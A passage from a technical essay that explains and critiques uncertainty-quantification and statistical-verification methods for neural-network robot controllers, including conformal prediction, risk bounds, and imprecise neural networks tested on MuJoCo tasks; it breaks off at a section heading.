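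Raising the coverage of credal sets with a conformal radius can make them much less precise. On CIFAR-10, sets that contained the true distribution for 80 per cent of the images led to an average of 1.72 labels out of ten. At 90 per cent, the average rose to 6.55. A few images on which the network is badly wrong determine the radius for all the others.

### Testing whether a credal set can be right

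Checking a credal set is simple when true distributions are available. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) does this with the human labels for CIFAR-10, as Hofman and colleagues did. It checks a box by comparing each true probability with its interval, and a hull by using a linear programme to find whether some weighted average of the members' forecasts equals the true distribution. The hull check is harsh when there are more classes than networks, because the hull then has no volume and the true distribution will almost never lie exactly in it, even if it is very close.

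There is usually only one outcome per input, which is too few to check directly whether the true distribution lies in the hull of the members' predictions. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, therefore test the weaker property that some weighting of the members, possibly different for each input, is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same forecast, the outcomes occur with the forecast frequencies. If the true distribution always lies in the hull, such a weighting must exist, so if none exists, the hull must exclude the true distribution for at least some inputs.

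The test first trains a small network on separate data to find good weights. It then computes the calibration error of the weighted forecast on test data. To see how large this error would be by chance, it repeatedly draws artificial outcomes from the weighted forecast and computes the error each time (100 times in the experiments). If the real error exceeds 95 per cent of the artificial ones, the test rejects the credal set. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) introduced an earlier version that used the same weights for all inputs. In simulations with 400 test cases, the earlier version rejected correct sets less often than its nominal rate and, with most error measures, missed more faulty sets than the new test. The new test stayed closer to the nominal rate, though in the two-class simulations it sometimes rejected correct sets too often because the learned weights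 were not quite the best.

Passing the test is weak evidence that an ensemble's intervals are right. Suppose three quarters of the robot's runs are on linoleum, where it succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and the rest are on stone, where it succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Its overall success rate is 80 per cent. An ensemble that gives the interval 0.75 to 0.85 for every start state should pass, because forecasting 0.80 everywhere is calibrated and falls within its bounds. But the interval excludes the robot's actual success rate on both floors.

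The results on real images also depend on the error measure. Jürgens and colleagues tested deep ensembles of ten networks and did not reject them on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of ResNet-18 networks passed with a p-value of 1.0 under an error based on Kullback–Leibler divergence but failed with a p-value of 0.0 under one based on squared differences. Accuracy did not predict the outcome either. On CIFAR-10, a set of forecasts from one network with random units switched off (dropout) passed with 51 per cent accuracy, while two others failed with about 90 per cent.

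An engineer who cares about one payoff can test its interval directly by replaying a start state many times and checking whether the average payoff is compatible with the lower and upper previsions. This takes many replays because the payoff varies widely. Under network 1's forecast for the robot, its standard deviation is about 1.55, mostly because of the rare collisions. After 100 replays, the average is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, which is most of the width of the interval being tested. Reducing this uncertainty to 0.05 takes about 3,700 replays.

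### One run is one data point

Cutting runs into video frames made the likelihood intervals too narrow, and the same mistake is possible in calibration. A robot that records its state ten times a second produces 59,400 records in 99 one-minute runs. Engineers who treated these records as independent during calibration would calculate a standard deviation of 0.0009 for their coverage. If errors within each run are strongly dependent, the true standard deviation can be close to 0.022, the value for 99 independent data points.

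To bound the robot's position at every moment of a run, the engineers can score each of the 99 runs by its largest position error and rank the scores. The resulting band contains the entire path in 95 per cent of runs. Calibrating each moment separately would not achieve this, because the misses at different moments can fall in different runs.

The calibration runs must also be exchangeable with the runs in deployment. This fails if each run starts where the last one ended, if the engineers choose easy start states for calibration, or if they retrain the controller afterwards. A retrained controller makes the robot visit different states, so the old errors no longer represent the new ones.

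Statistical verification of controllers builds on scores of this kind. In *Statistical Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2022), Xin Qin and colleagues trained a surrogate model, a quick-to-compute function that predicts how comfortably a simulated run will meet its specification from the simulation's parameters. They then used conformal prediction to bound the surrogate's error. For the robot, suppose the surrogate predicts a clearance of at least 0.30 metres for every start state in the home corridor, and the 95th smallest overestimate in 99 calibration runs from that corridor is 0.22 metres. A random run there will then keep at least 0.08 metres from every obstacle with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This guarantee holds even if the surrogate is inaccurate, but a poor surrogate gives a weaker bound. Qin and colleagues also divide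 the parameter space into smaller regions to find those where the guarantee is strong enough, which brings the average guarantee closer to a guarantee for each start state.

### Risk from sampled runs

A designer who only needs to know how bad the worst runs are does not need predictions. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) reduce each run to one robustness value, the smallest margin by which the run satisfied the specification at any time, which is negative if the run violated the specification. They take the negative of this value as the run's loss and bound two risk measures. The value at risk at level 0.9 is a loss that at least 90 per cent of runs do not exceed. The conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst tenth of runs.

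For the value at risk, their bound takes a slightly higher quantile of the sampled costs. With N independent runs and confidence 1 − δ, it raises the level by

c = √( ln(π²N²/(3δ)) / (2N) ).

With 50,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence, c is 0.016, so the 91.6 per cent quantile of the sample bounds the true 90 per cent quantile (the value at risk). The formula gives no finite bound below about 890 runs. Ranking the costs directly needs far fewer runs. The largest cost among 29 independent runs is at least the true value at risk with a probability of at least 1 − 0.9²⁹, or 95.3 per cent.

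Cleaveland and colleagues trained six neural-network controllers to steer a one-tenth-scale racing car around a hallway corner, using distances from a laser scanner. They simulated 50,000 runs of each controller with each of three scanner models. One was the ideal scanner used in training, one randomly lost five of its 21 rays, and one was a generative network trained on readings from the real car.

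With the ideal scanner, all six controllers had a negative value at risk, from −0.091 to −0.037, so at least 90 per cent of runs kept a safe distance from the walls. With the generative scanner, all six values were positive, from 0.055 to 0.122. The controller with the lowest risk on the ideal scanner had the highest on the generative one, and the controller with the lowest risk on the generative scanner had ranked fifth on the ideal one. Fifty thousand runs with the ideal scanner gave very precise risk estimates for that system, but those estimates did not hold for the generative scanner.

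The paper also bounds how much the risk can grow when the system changes. If the real system's path always stays within Δ of the model's path under the same random conditions, the risk grows by at most Δ. If Δ varies from run to run, the risk grows by at most the risk of Δ, provided the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. The researchers estimated the differences between the paths from 5,000 pairs of runs with the two faulty scanners. For the best controller with the generative scanner, this gave a bound of 1.63 on the conditional value at risk, while direct sampling gave a value of 0.10. They also report a tighter bound of 0.81 for the value at risk, but the theorem does not support it because that measure does not generally satisfy the condition on sums.

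Their experiment with an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline was more encouraging. They ran four controllers 5,000 times on a simplified model and 300 times in a detailed physics simulator, and the controllers that were riskier in the simplified model were also riskier in the simulator. A designer can't tell beforehand which of the two experiments a new robot will resemble.

When a test compares six controllers on the same runs and each controller's bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, the confidence that all six bounds hold can be as low as 70 per cent. Setting δ to 0.05/6 for each bound raises this to at least 95 per cent. Alternatively, testing the chosen controller on fresh runs gives a bound for that controller with 95 per cent confidence.

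### Coverage under distribution shift

All of these guarantees assume that the robot will meet the conditions in which the engineers calibrated it. For a contaminated class, it is easy to calculate what happens otherwise. Let P be the distribution of runs during calibration, and suppose that future runs follow (1 − α)P + αR, where R can be anything. The intervals cover 95 per cent of the runs that come from P and, in the worst case, none of those that come from R. The coverage is therefore at least

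0.95(1 − α),

which is 90.25 per cent for α = 0.05. This holds for every R, including floors, loads and faults that nobody has thought of.

Engineers who want 95 per cent coverage despite the contamination must calibrate for 0.95/(1 − α). At α = 0.02 this is 96.9 per cent, and the 97th smallest of the 99 errors is enough. At α = 0.05 it is 100 per cent, which requires an interval containing every possible score. Because α applies to whole runs, small risks at each time step add up. Something unforeseen that happens with a probability of 0.0001 in each of 600 time steps affects about 6 per cent of runs. If the robot moves permanently to the stone wing, α is 1 there and the lower bound on coverage is zero.

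Robust conformal prediction, which Cauchois, Gupta, Ali and Duchi proposed in *Robust Validation* (2020), protects against all distributions of the errors within a chosen divergence of the calibration distribution. Let b be the coverage after the shift and c the coverage before it. With Kullback–Leibler divergence and a radius of r, the worst case is the smallest b for which

b ln(b/c) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − c)) ≤ r.

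With r = 0.016, intervals that covered 95 per cent may fall to about 91. To keep 95, the engineers need c to be 98 per cent, so they use the 98th smallest of their 99 errors. This takes no extra data, but they must know r in advance, and runs from the old corridor don't show how far the next one will differ. The choice of divergence also matters. If stone produces errors larger than any possible on linoleum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite even if stone is rare, so no finite radius covers this case, although a contaminated class can include it.

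Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, needs no limit on the shift, but it has to see the outcome of each run before the next. It adjusts the miss rate used in the ranking after every run:

ε(t+1) = ε(t) + γ(ε − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if not, ε is the target, and γ is a step size. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0095, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. When the updates for T runs are added up, the intermediate rates cancel, so the average miss rate differs from the target by exactly (ε(1) − ε(T+1))/(γT). The working rate can't leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ, because outside 0 to 1 the interval is either infinite or empty and the next update pushes the rate back. The difference therefore shrinks towards zero whatever the environment does, without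 any assumption of exchangeability.

For the robot, with a starting rate of 0.05, the share of misses is guaranteed to be at most 11 per cent after 100 runs and 5.6 per cent after 1,000. A larger γ lowers this limit faster but makes the intervals fluctuate more. Five misses in a row reduce the working rate to 0.0025, at which 99 calibration runs are too few to give a finite interval. The method also adapts to a stone floor only after its intervals have failed there, and some of those failures may be collisions.

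## Bounding a controller's performance with an imprecise neural network

Robust conformal prediction requires a limit on the shift in advance, and adaptive conformal inference adjusts only after its intervals have failed. The method in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2024) needs neither a known shift nor runs from the new conditions. It trains an ensemble to predict a range for the performance score from the start state, then finds the ensemble's lowest prediction and subtracts a margin. The score should reach the resulting threshold in at least 95 per cent of runs, whichever distribution in a certain family the start states come from.

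The ensemble is a surrogate for the simulation. The controller is a separate, already trained network, and the method treats the closed loop as a black box that takes a start state and returns a score. For the delivery robot, the surrogate would take the robot's starting position and speed and the positions of the people around it, and predict a clearance between, say, 0.42 and 0.55 metres. Qin and colleagues used a surrogate in the same way but measured its error on held-out runs. The new method has no such calibration step, so its guarantee has to come from how the ensemble is trained.

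### Two bounds from several networks

An imprecise neural network (INN) consists of k networks f₁, …, fₖ, each of which maps a start state x to one predicted score. Its outputs are

ℓ(x) = min fᵢ(x) and u(x) = max fᵢ(x).

Dutta and colleagues use the width u(x) − ℓ(x) as their measure of uncertainty. The width is finite, continuous and monotone, and it is zero when the bounds coincide. They acknowledge that the interval resembles a credal set only heuristically. Each member returns a number instead of a distribution, so there is no set of distributions to take expectations over.

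In an ordinary deep ensemble, each network learns to predict the score on its own. The INN's members train jointly with a loss adapted from the interval neural networks of Luis Oala and colleagues (2020). For a single run with score y, this loss is

max(y − u(x), 0)² + max(ℓ(x) − y, 0)² + β(u(x) − ℓ(x)).

The first two terms penalise scores outside the interval, and the third penalises width. Suppose three networks predict clearances of 0.42, 0.48 and 0.55 metres and the actual clearance is 0.60. The score exceeds the upper bound by 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to the loss. With β = 0.001, the width of 0.13 adds another 0.00013. Raising the upper bound lowers the loss as long as scores exceed it by more than β/2 on average, so a smaller β leads to wider intervals. At any one start state, only the highest and lowest predictions affect the loss, so that run provides no gradient for the middle network.

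Like a calibrated interval, the interval from this loss encloses individual scores rather than the expected score, so its width includes run-to-run variation.

The full loss takes the worst case over sets of distributions:

sup over P_X of E_X [ sup E(max(y − u(x), 0)²) + sup E(max(ℓ(x) − y, 0)²) + β(u(x) − ℓ(x)) ].

The outer supremum runs over distributions of start states, and the inner ones run over distributions of the score given the start state. The two inner suprema may be attained at different distributions, one with high scores and one with low scores. For a contaminated class, the outer supremum equals (1 − α) times the average loss under the known distribution plus α times the largest loss at any start state. Dutta and colleagues do not report the α they used in their experiments or how their training program evaluates the suprema, so it is unclear how much the trained networks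 differ from networks trained on the plain average loss.

### Searching for the widest gap

Simulated runs take time, so the method chooses start states where the networks disagree most. This is a form of active learning, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw N start states from the whole start region, run the simulator from each, and train the INN on the scores.
2. Find the start state x* with the greatest width.
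3. Draw N more start states uniformly from a small box around x*, in which no coordinate differs from that of x* by more than δ, and simulate those runs.
4. Add the new runs to the training data, retrain the INN, and return to step 2 until M rounds are complete.

The study used N = 200, M = 20 and δ = 0.05, so each INN trained on 200 + 20 × 200 = 4,200 runs. Earlier verification methods often chose runs with Gaussian processes, statistical models that provide their own uncertainty estimates but scale poorly beyond about ten dimensions. Dutta and colleagues write that their experiments confirm this weakness, although their tables compare the INN only with conformal methods.

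The paper describes δ = 0.05 as half of the simulators' full range. A box that spans half the range in every dimension fills a sixteenth of a four-dimensional region but only about one part in 140 trillion of a 47-dimensional one. Twenty boxes can therefore cover much of the start region for the simplest task but practically none of it for the hardest, so nearly every new start state there lies outside all the boxes. The bounds can hold for these states only if the score changes smoothly enough for the networks to interpolate.

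The description of δ also doesn't fit every task's default settings. In Farama Foundation's documentation for the current version of the simulators, start positions vary by up to 0.1 in either direction in *Half Cheetah*, as the description requires, but by only 0.01 in *Humanoid* and 0.005 in *Hopper*. With those smaller defaults, a box around any start state would contain the whole region, and the search would only add random samples. The researchers may have enlarged the start regions for these tasks, but they do not list the regions they used.

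No experiment trains the same INN on 4,200 randomly chosen start states, so the benefit of the search is unmeasured. The method could also waste runs on a noisy system, because the search may keep returning to a start state with highly variable scores, whose interval stays wide no matter how often it is sampled. This problem is largely absent in the simulators, whose documentation describes random noise only in the start state.

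### How Sherlock finds a maximum

The study finds the greatest width with a verification program called Sherlock, because trying random start states would be unreliable in 47 dimensions. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) introduced Sherlock to compute a guaranteed range for a network's output over a region of inputs. It works with networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear wherever the same neurons are active, but the range is hard to compute because a network with 100 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of active neurons.

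A mixed-integer linear program can represent these combinations exactly. Wang, Lozano and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing over an ensemble of neural networks*, write out the standard encoding. Let h be a neuron's weighted input, r its output, and A < 0 and B > 0 known limits on h. The encoding adds a variable z that can only be 0 or 1, with the constraints

h ≤ r ≤ h − A(1 − z) and 0 ≤ r ≤ Bz.

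If z = 1, the first pair of inequalities forces r = h. If z = 0, the second pair forces r = 0, and the first pair then requires h ≤ 0. Each value of z therefore reproduces one branch of the neuron. Every constraint is linear except the requirement that z be a whole number. The solver's speed depends strongly on how tight the limits A and B are.

Solving one large program for the maximum can be slow, so Sherlock alternates between a fast search and a thorough one. The fast search climbs from a random input, using a linear program at each step to find the best point in the current linear piece. When it stops improving at some value v, the mixed-integer solver checks whether any input in the region gives at least v plus a small tolerance. If so, the climb restarts from that input. Otherwise, v plus the tolerance is a proven upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by at most the tolerance.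 Each restart raises v by at least the tolerance, so the procedure must end. With a tolerance of 0.01, climbing from 0.30 to a maximum of 0.50 takes at most 20 restarts. Sherlock bounds the minimum the same way, searching downward.

The worst-case time still grows exponentially, because the problem is NP-hard. In the 2017 tests, Sherlock scaled consistently to random dense networks of up to 100 neurons and random sparse ones of up to 250, and it handled some application networks with as many as 1,500. The INN's members have 100 neurons each, which is small enough for Sherlock.

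An ensemble requires more computation than one network, and how much more depends on the quantity being bounded. The lowest value of ℓ(x) is the smallest of the members' separate minima, so three networks need three searches over 100 neurons each. The greatest width is the largest difference fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) between any two members given the same input, and finding it can be split into six searches over 200 neurons each. Maximising the ensemble's average, the problem that Wang, Lozano and colleagues study, would require a single search over all 300 neurons.

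In the study, finding the greatest width took an average of 1.3 seconds for the four-dimensional task and 31 seconds for one of the 47-dimensional tasks. The slowest task, which had 29 dimensions, averaged 127 seconds with a standard deviation of 199. The researchers used a 96-core processor with 800 gigabytes of memory and stopped any search after 5,000 seconds. An unfinished search at this stage only makes the method less efficient, since the program can sample around any start state. An unfinished search during the computation of the final bound, however, could miss the lowest prediction.

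### From the networks to one threshold

After the last round, a second algorithm computes the performance bound. It minimises ℓ(x) over each explored region, takes the lowest of these minima, and subtracts the slack λβ to get the threshold. By the study's theorem, the threshold covers at least 1 − 1/λ of runs, so the user chooses λ to set that share. With λ = 20 the share is at least 95 per cent, and β = 0.001 gives a slack of 0.02. If the lowest predicted clearance for the delivery robot is 0.22 metres, the reported threshold is 0.20 metres. Covering 99 per cent would take λ = 100, which would raise the slack to 0.10 and lower the threshold to 0.12 metres.

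The algorithm's list of explored regions includes the whole start region as well as the boxes. Taken literally, this means the search over the whole region already covers the parts of the boxes inside it, so the boxes can affect the minimum only where they extend past its edge. The boxes also define the family of distributions to which the theorem applies.

Sherlock proves that the INN predicts at least 0.22 for every start state in the region, but not that the robot always keeps that distance. Whether the bound holds in real runs depends entirely on how well the trained interval encloses the scores.

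### Ten simulated robots

Dutta and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using the Gym collection of test environments. The tasks range from balancing a pole on a cart, where the start state has four dimensions, to making a human-like figure walk or stand up, where it has 47. For each task, they trained a controller for ten million time steps with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. The controllers had two layers of 256 units. Each INN had three networks, each with two layers of 50 units.

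The score was the average reward per time step over the whole run. The table gives the lower bounds for three values of β, all with λ = 20.

| Task | Dimensions | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 6 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 8.94 |
| Reacher | 8 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.28 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Hopper | 12 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
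| Half-cheetah | 18 | 3.97 | 9.1 | 8.71 |
| Walker2d | 18 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Ant | 29 | −1.29 | −1.58 | −0.98 |
| Humanoid | 47 | 4.72 | 4.50 | 4.99 |
| Humanoid standup | 47 | 121.2 | 100 | 143.6 |

To check the bounds, the researchers simulated runs from 20,000 start states drawn uniformly from the whole region. In every task and for every β, at least 99.1 per cent of the scores were above the bound, more than the guaranteed 95 per cent.

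High coverage does not make a bound useful, since a sufficiently low threshold always holds. For the half-cheetah, the bound of 3.97 held in every run, but the bound of 9.1 held in 99.8 per cent of them, so the first was needlessly low by more than 5. Most of that gap must come from the networks, because the slack was only 0.002 for the lower bound and 0.02 for the higher one. The study gives one bound per setting, so it is unclear how much the bounds would change if the same INN were retrained.

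If start states are drawn uniformly, ranking sampled runs would give a comparable guarantee without networks or a verification program. The lowest score in 59 independent runs is a lower bound with 95 per cent coverage and 95 per cent confidence. The INN is worth the extra effort only if its bound also holds for other distributions of start states, but the test of the lower bounds used only the uniform distribution.

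### Comparison with conformal prediction

The researchers also compared the INN's intervals, widened by the slack on each side, with those of conformal prediction at 95 per cent. They gave conformal prediction the same runs, divided into a training set and a calibration set. When the test runs came from the same mixture as the training runs, conformal prediction covered between 93 and 97 per cent of scores at β = 0.001, and the INN covered 99 or 100 per cent. The conformal guarantee allows coverage to fall slightly below 95 per cent for individual calibration sets, so the four results of 93 per cent do not contradict it.

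In a second test, start states were sampled uniformly from the whole region. This is a distribution shift for conformal prediction, because most of the calibration runs came from the boxes. The table shows coverage and average width at β = 0.001. The results for robust conformal prediction use γ = 0.02, where γ is the size of the shift that the method allows for.

| Task | Conformal | Robust conformal, γ = 0.02 | INN |
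|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 100% / 0.0012 | 97% / 0.0012 | 100% / 0.042 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 94% / 0.0067 | 99% / 0.0079 | 100% / 0.051 |
| Reacher | 91% / 0.033 | 97% / 0.036 | 100% / 0.085 |
| Swimmer | 92% / 0.0028 | 95% / 0.0036 | 100% / 0.050 |
| Hopper | 97% / 2.9 | 98% / 3.3 | 100% / 2.5 |
| Half-cheetah | 93% / 0.49 | 96% / 0.54 | 100% / 1.9 |
| Walker2d | 94% / 5.2 | 96% / 5.6 | 99% / 5.2 |
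| Ant | 94% / 3.2 | 97% / 4.1 | 100% / 4.3 |
| Humanoid | 98% / 2.7 | 97% / 3.0 | 99% / 2.8 |
| Humanoid standup | 95% / 143 | 98% / 178 | 99% / 305 |

Ordinary conformal prediction covered fewer than 95 per cent of scores on six of the ten tasks, with a low of 91 per cent. The INN stayed above its target on all ten. But robust conformal prediction with γ = 0.02 also reached 95 per cent on every task, and its intervals were narrower than the INN's on seven. Choosing that γ after seeing the results gives it an unfair advantage, since the INN doesn't require the user to guess γ. Even at γ = 0.04, the largest value tested, robust conformal prediction had narrower intervals than the INN on six tasks and covered at least 98 per cent of scores on all ten.

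Robust conformal prediction kept its coverage partly by luck. If the first 200 start states were uniform, they make up less than a twentieth of the data. In high dimensions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the uniform distribution from the training mixture is then about ln 21, or 3.0, far above any γ in the experiment. Coverage held because the surrogate's errors changed much less than the start states did.

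The shift in this test also comes from the method's own choice of runs. Engineers who expect uniform start states could draw them uniformly for a few hundred of the 4,200 runs and reserve those runs for calibration. Ordinary conformal prediction would then have its usual guarantee, with no shift to correct for. A harder test would concentrate the start states in an awkward part of the region, which is the situation the INN's theorem is meant for.

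On the hopper, the INN had higher coverage and a narrower average interval than either of the other two methods. The conformal intervals had the same width at every start state, whereas the INN's could be narrow where the score was easy to predict. Engineers could combine the two methods by calibrating the INN's interval on held-out runs, with the same four steps as for any other ensemble, but the study does not include this combination.

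### Where the width comes from

In the first test on the inverted pendulum, the INN's interval was 0.041 wide, about 34 times the width of the conformal interval (0.0012). Nearly all of the INN's width is slack, which adds 0.02 on each side with λ = 20 and β = 0.001. The remaining 0.001 or so comes from the networks' disagreement and is about the width of the conformal interval.

The same calculation for other values of β shows a different problem. The widths below are from the first test, and the conformal widths are from the comparison at β = 0.001.

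| Task | Conformal | INN, β = 0.0001 | INN, β = 0.001 | INN, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Part due to slack* | *none* | *0.004* | *0.04* | *0.4* |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.0012 | 0.62 | 0.041 | 0.45 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.0067 | 3.55 | 0.051 | 0.41 |
| Swimmer | 0.0028 | 0.09 | 0.049 | 0.41 |
| Reacher | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.076 | 0.43 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.49 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

At β = 0.01, the slack makes up almost all of the interval's width on the first four tasks. At β = 0.0001 it is negligible, but the double pendulum's interval grows to 3.55, about 500 times the conformal width. With such a weak penalty on width, training probably ended long before the bounds had moved close to each other. The half-cheetah's interval is at least six times as wide as the conformal one at every β, and the slack is never the main cause of that difference.

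Dutta and colleagues note that the widths do not rise or fall steadily with β, and suggest that there may be an optimal value. A simple case shows why there should be one. Suppose scores from a given start state follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the networks minimise the loss exactly for that distribution. The full width, including slack, is 0.59 at β = 0.0001, 0.48 at β = 0.001 and 0.65 at β = 0.01. It is larger at both ends because a small β pushes the learned bounds apart and a large β increases the slack. With λ = 20, the width is smallest when β is about 2 per cent of the standard deviation.

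β should therefore be proportional to the spread of the score, but the study uses the same values for tasks with very different scales. Judging from the conformal widths, a β of 0.001 was more than a hundred times too large for the inverted pendulum and several hundred times too small for the humanoid standup task. Dividing each task's scores by their standard deviation before training would easily correct this, but would not by itself fix the incomplete training at small β.

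The study's additional tables also probably contain a copying error. For the reacher and the swimmer, the INN's second-test results are identical at β = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, including widths of 0.44 and 0.41. At the smaller β, the slack accounts for only 0.004 of each width, and the first test gave widths of 0.048 and 0.09.

### What the average reward can hide

The method accepts any numerical score, so a bound is only as informative as the score it bounds. For the inverted pendulum, the lower bounds at the two larger values of β are 0.98 and 0.80. Each equals 1 minus the slack, so the lowest score that the networks predicted for any start state was 1.00 in both cases. A surrogate that returned 1 for every start state would have given the same bounds.

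According to Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum*, the cart receives a reward of 1 for each time step in which the pole is upright, and the run ends when the pole tilts by more than 0.2 radians or after 1,000 steps. Before version 5 of the simulators, a bug gave this reward on every step, even the one on which the pole fell, so the average reward per step was always 1, however long the pole stayed up. In version 5, the step on which the pole falls gets no reward, so a run that ends in a fall after 50 steps averages 49/50, or 0.98. Dutta and colleagues do not state which version they used. In the earlier versions, the bound of 0.98 would not show whether the pole fell, and in version 5 it would rule out only falls in the first 49 steps.

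Other tasks have a similar problem. In Farama Foundation's *Inverted Double Pendulum*, each step earns 10 minus small penalties. The largest penalty is the squared difference between 2 metres and the height of the upper pole's tip. With the poles upright and the tip at 1.2 metres, a step therefore earns 9.36. The run ends when the tip drops to 1 metre, where a step would earn 9.0. If the tip sinks steadily from the first step, the average is about 9.2 under the old rule, before a deduction for speed, so a controller that never balances the poles may satisfy the study's best bound of 9.1.

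The humanoid earns 5 for each step on which it is healthy, plus a reward for forward speed. Its penalty for large actions cannot exceed 0.27 per step, since the 17 torques are each limited to 0.4. A humanoid that stays in place and then topples would therefore earn at least 4.73 per step under the old rule, apart from any penalty for contact forces, which is more than the bound of 4.50 at β = 0.001. For the hopper, the worse run can have the higher average. The hopper earns 1 per healthy step plus its forward speed in metres per second, so it averages 1 if it stands still for 1,000 steps, but about 2 if it lunges forward at one metre per second and falls after 50 steps.

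The half-cheetah's bound is easier to interpret. The robot's runs never end early, so its average reward is the total divided by 1,000. The reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A bound of 9.1 therefore means the robot averaged at least 9.1 metres per second in nearly all the test runs, which would be impossible if it had spent much of the time on its back.

Even a well-chosen score would not show how closely these simulations resemble real robots. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes the robot models as dating from around 2012 and unrealistic compared with actual robots. It adds that current training algorithms can solve even the hardest tasks.

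A more informative score for the pendulum would be 0.2 minus the largest tilt during the run, which becomes negative when the pole falls. The same algorithms could bound this score, and a positive threshold would mean that the pole stayed up. But this score may be harder to learn, because one of two nearly identical start states can lead to a small tilt and the other to a fall. The networks are continuous functions and can only approximate that jump with a steep slope, so the INN would need many more runs or a much wider interval near the boundary between success and failure.

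## What the proof of the performance bound establishes

The INN's performance threshold is the lowest score that its networks predict, minus the slack λβ. Sherlock proves the first number. The size of the slack comes from a theorem about how well the trained interval encloses actual scores. Let A be the event that the score y of a run from start state x lies in the widened interval,

ℓ(x) − λβ ≤ y ≤ u(x) + λβ.

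Dutta and colleagues consider a set of distributions of start states and, for each start state, a set of distributions of the score. Their Theorem 5.1 states that if both sets are compact, then

inf over P_X of E_X[ L(A | x) ] ≥ 1 − 1/λ,

where L(A | x) is the lower probability of A at start state x. With λ = 20, the widened interval should therefore contain at least 95 per cent of scores on average, even if an opponent chooses the least favourable distribution of start states and the least favourable distribution of scores at each of them. Compactness is a technical condition, and sets built from finitely many distributions satisfy it.

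The proof extends an older argument from a single distribution to sets of distributions. The older argument is sound under its assumptions, but the step that extends it does not hold in general.

### The argument for one distribution

Oala, Heiss and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks*, proved the original result for a different kind of network. They started with one trained network and replaced its weights with intervals around them, so that interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper output. They then trained these intervals with the loss that the INN later adopted, which adds β times the interval's width to the squared distances of scores outside it. Suppose that training has brought the average of this loss over a single distribution of start states and scores to a minimum. The proof then takes four steps:

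1. Raise the upper bound by a tiny amount c at every start state. The penalty on width grows by βc. The penalty on scores above the bound shrinks by about 2c times the mean violation E[max(y − u(x), 0)], which is the average amount by which scores exceed the upper bound, counting zero when they do not.
2. At a minimum these two changes must cancel, so the mean violation is β/2. Lowering the lower bound gives the same result for scores below it.
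3. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean m is at least a with a probability of at most m/a, because otherwise those cases alone would push the mean above m. The score therefore exceeds u(x) + λβ with a probability of at most (β/2)/(λβ) = 1/(2λ).
4. The same holds for scores below ℓ(x) − λβ. Adding the two probabilities gives at most 1/λ.

With β = 0.001 and λ = 20, the mean violation of each bound is 0.0005 and the slack is 0.02, which is 40 times as large. So at most one run in 40 can end above the widened interval, and at most one in 40 can end below it.

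The argument requires only a local minimum. The conclusion still holds if training stops while the bounds are too far apart, because the mean violations are then below β/2, but it can fail if training stops with the bounds too close together. A performance threshold uses only the lower bound, so for one distribution λ = 10 is enough to give 95 per cent coverage, with half the slack.

Markov's inequality is usually loose, because it is exact only when every violation is either zero or equal to the slack. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the widened interval for β = 0.001 and λ = 20 contains 98.3 per cent of them, compared with the guaranteed 95. The high coverage in the MuJoCo tests is therefore expected from the single-distribution argument and is not evidence that the bound holds for other distributions.

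The unwidened interval has no guarantee, since 1 − 1/λ is zero or negative for any λ up to 1. In experiments by Oala and colleagues, such intervals contained 89 per cent of the true values in an artificial signal-restoration task and 76 per cent in CT images of a patient whose scans were not in the training data. The paper suggests setting β close to the original network's mean absolute error. That may suit its purpose of showing doctors where a reconstructed image is unreliable, but with λ = 20 it would widen the interval by about twenty times that error on each side.

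The paper's main text presents the coverage as a probability for each given input, but its appendix derives only the average over inputs. For individual inputs, the appendix proves only that the share with a miss probability above η is at most 1/(λη). With λ = 20, up to half of the delivery robot's start states could have a miss probability above 10 per cent, or all of them could have one of 5 per cent.

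The first step of the proof also requires that each bound can move without the other. Interval networks allow this because their last layer has separate biases for the lower and upper bounds. In an ensemble, the upper bound is the highest output of any member at each start state. If network 1 is highest at half of the start states and lowest at the other half, adding a constant to its output raises the upper bound in the first half and the lower bound in the second. The mean violation is then guaranteed to be β/2 only if changing the networks' other weights can raise the upper bound alone, which may not be possible with two layers of 50 units.

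Oala and colleagues write that their bound holds only for the distribution of the training data. They also criticise conformal prediction because its exchangeability assumption rarely holds in practice, although their own assumption is no weaker. The INN study replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions to remove this limitation.

### The step to a set of distributions

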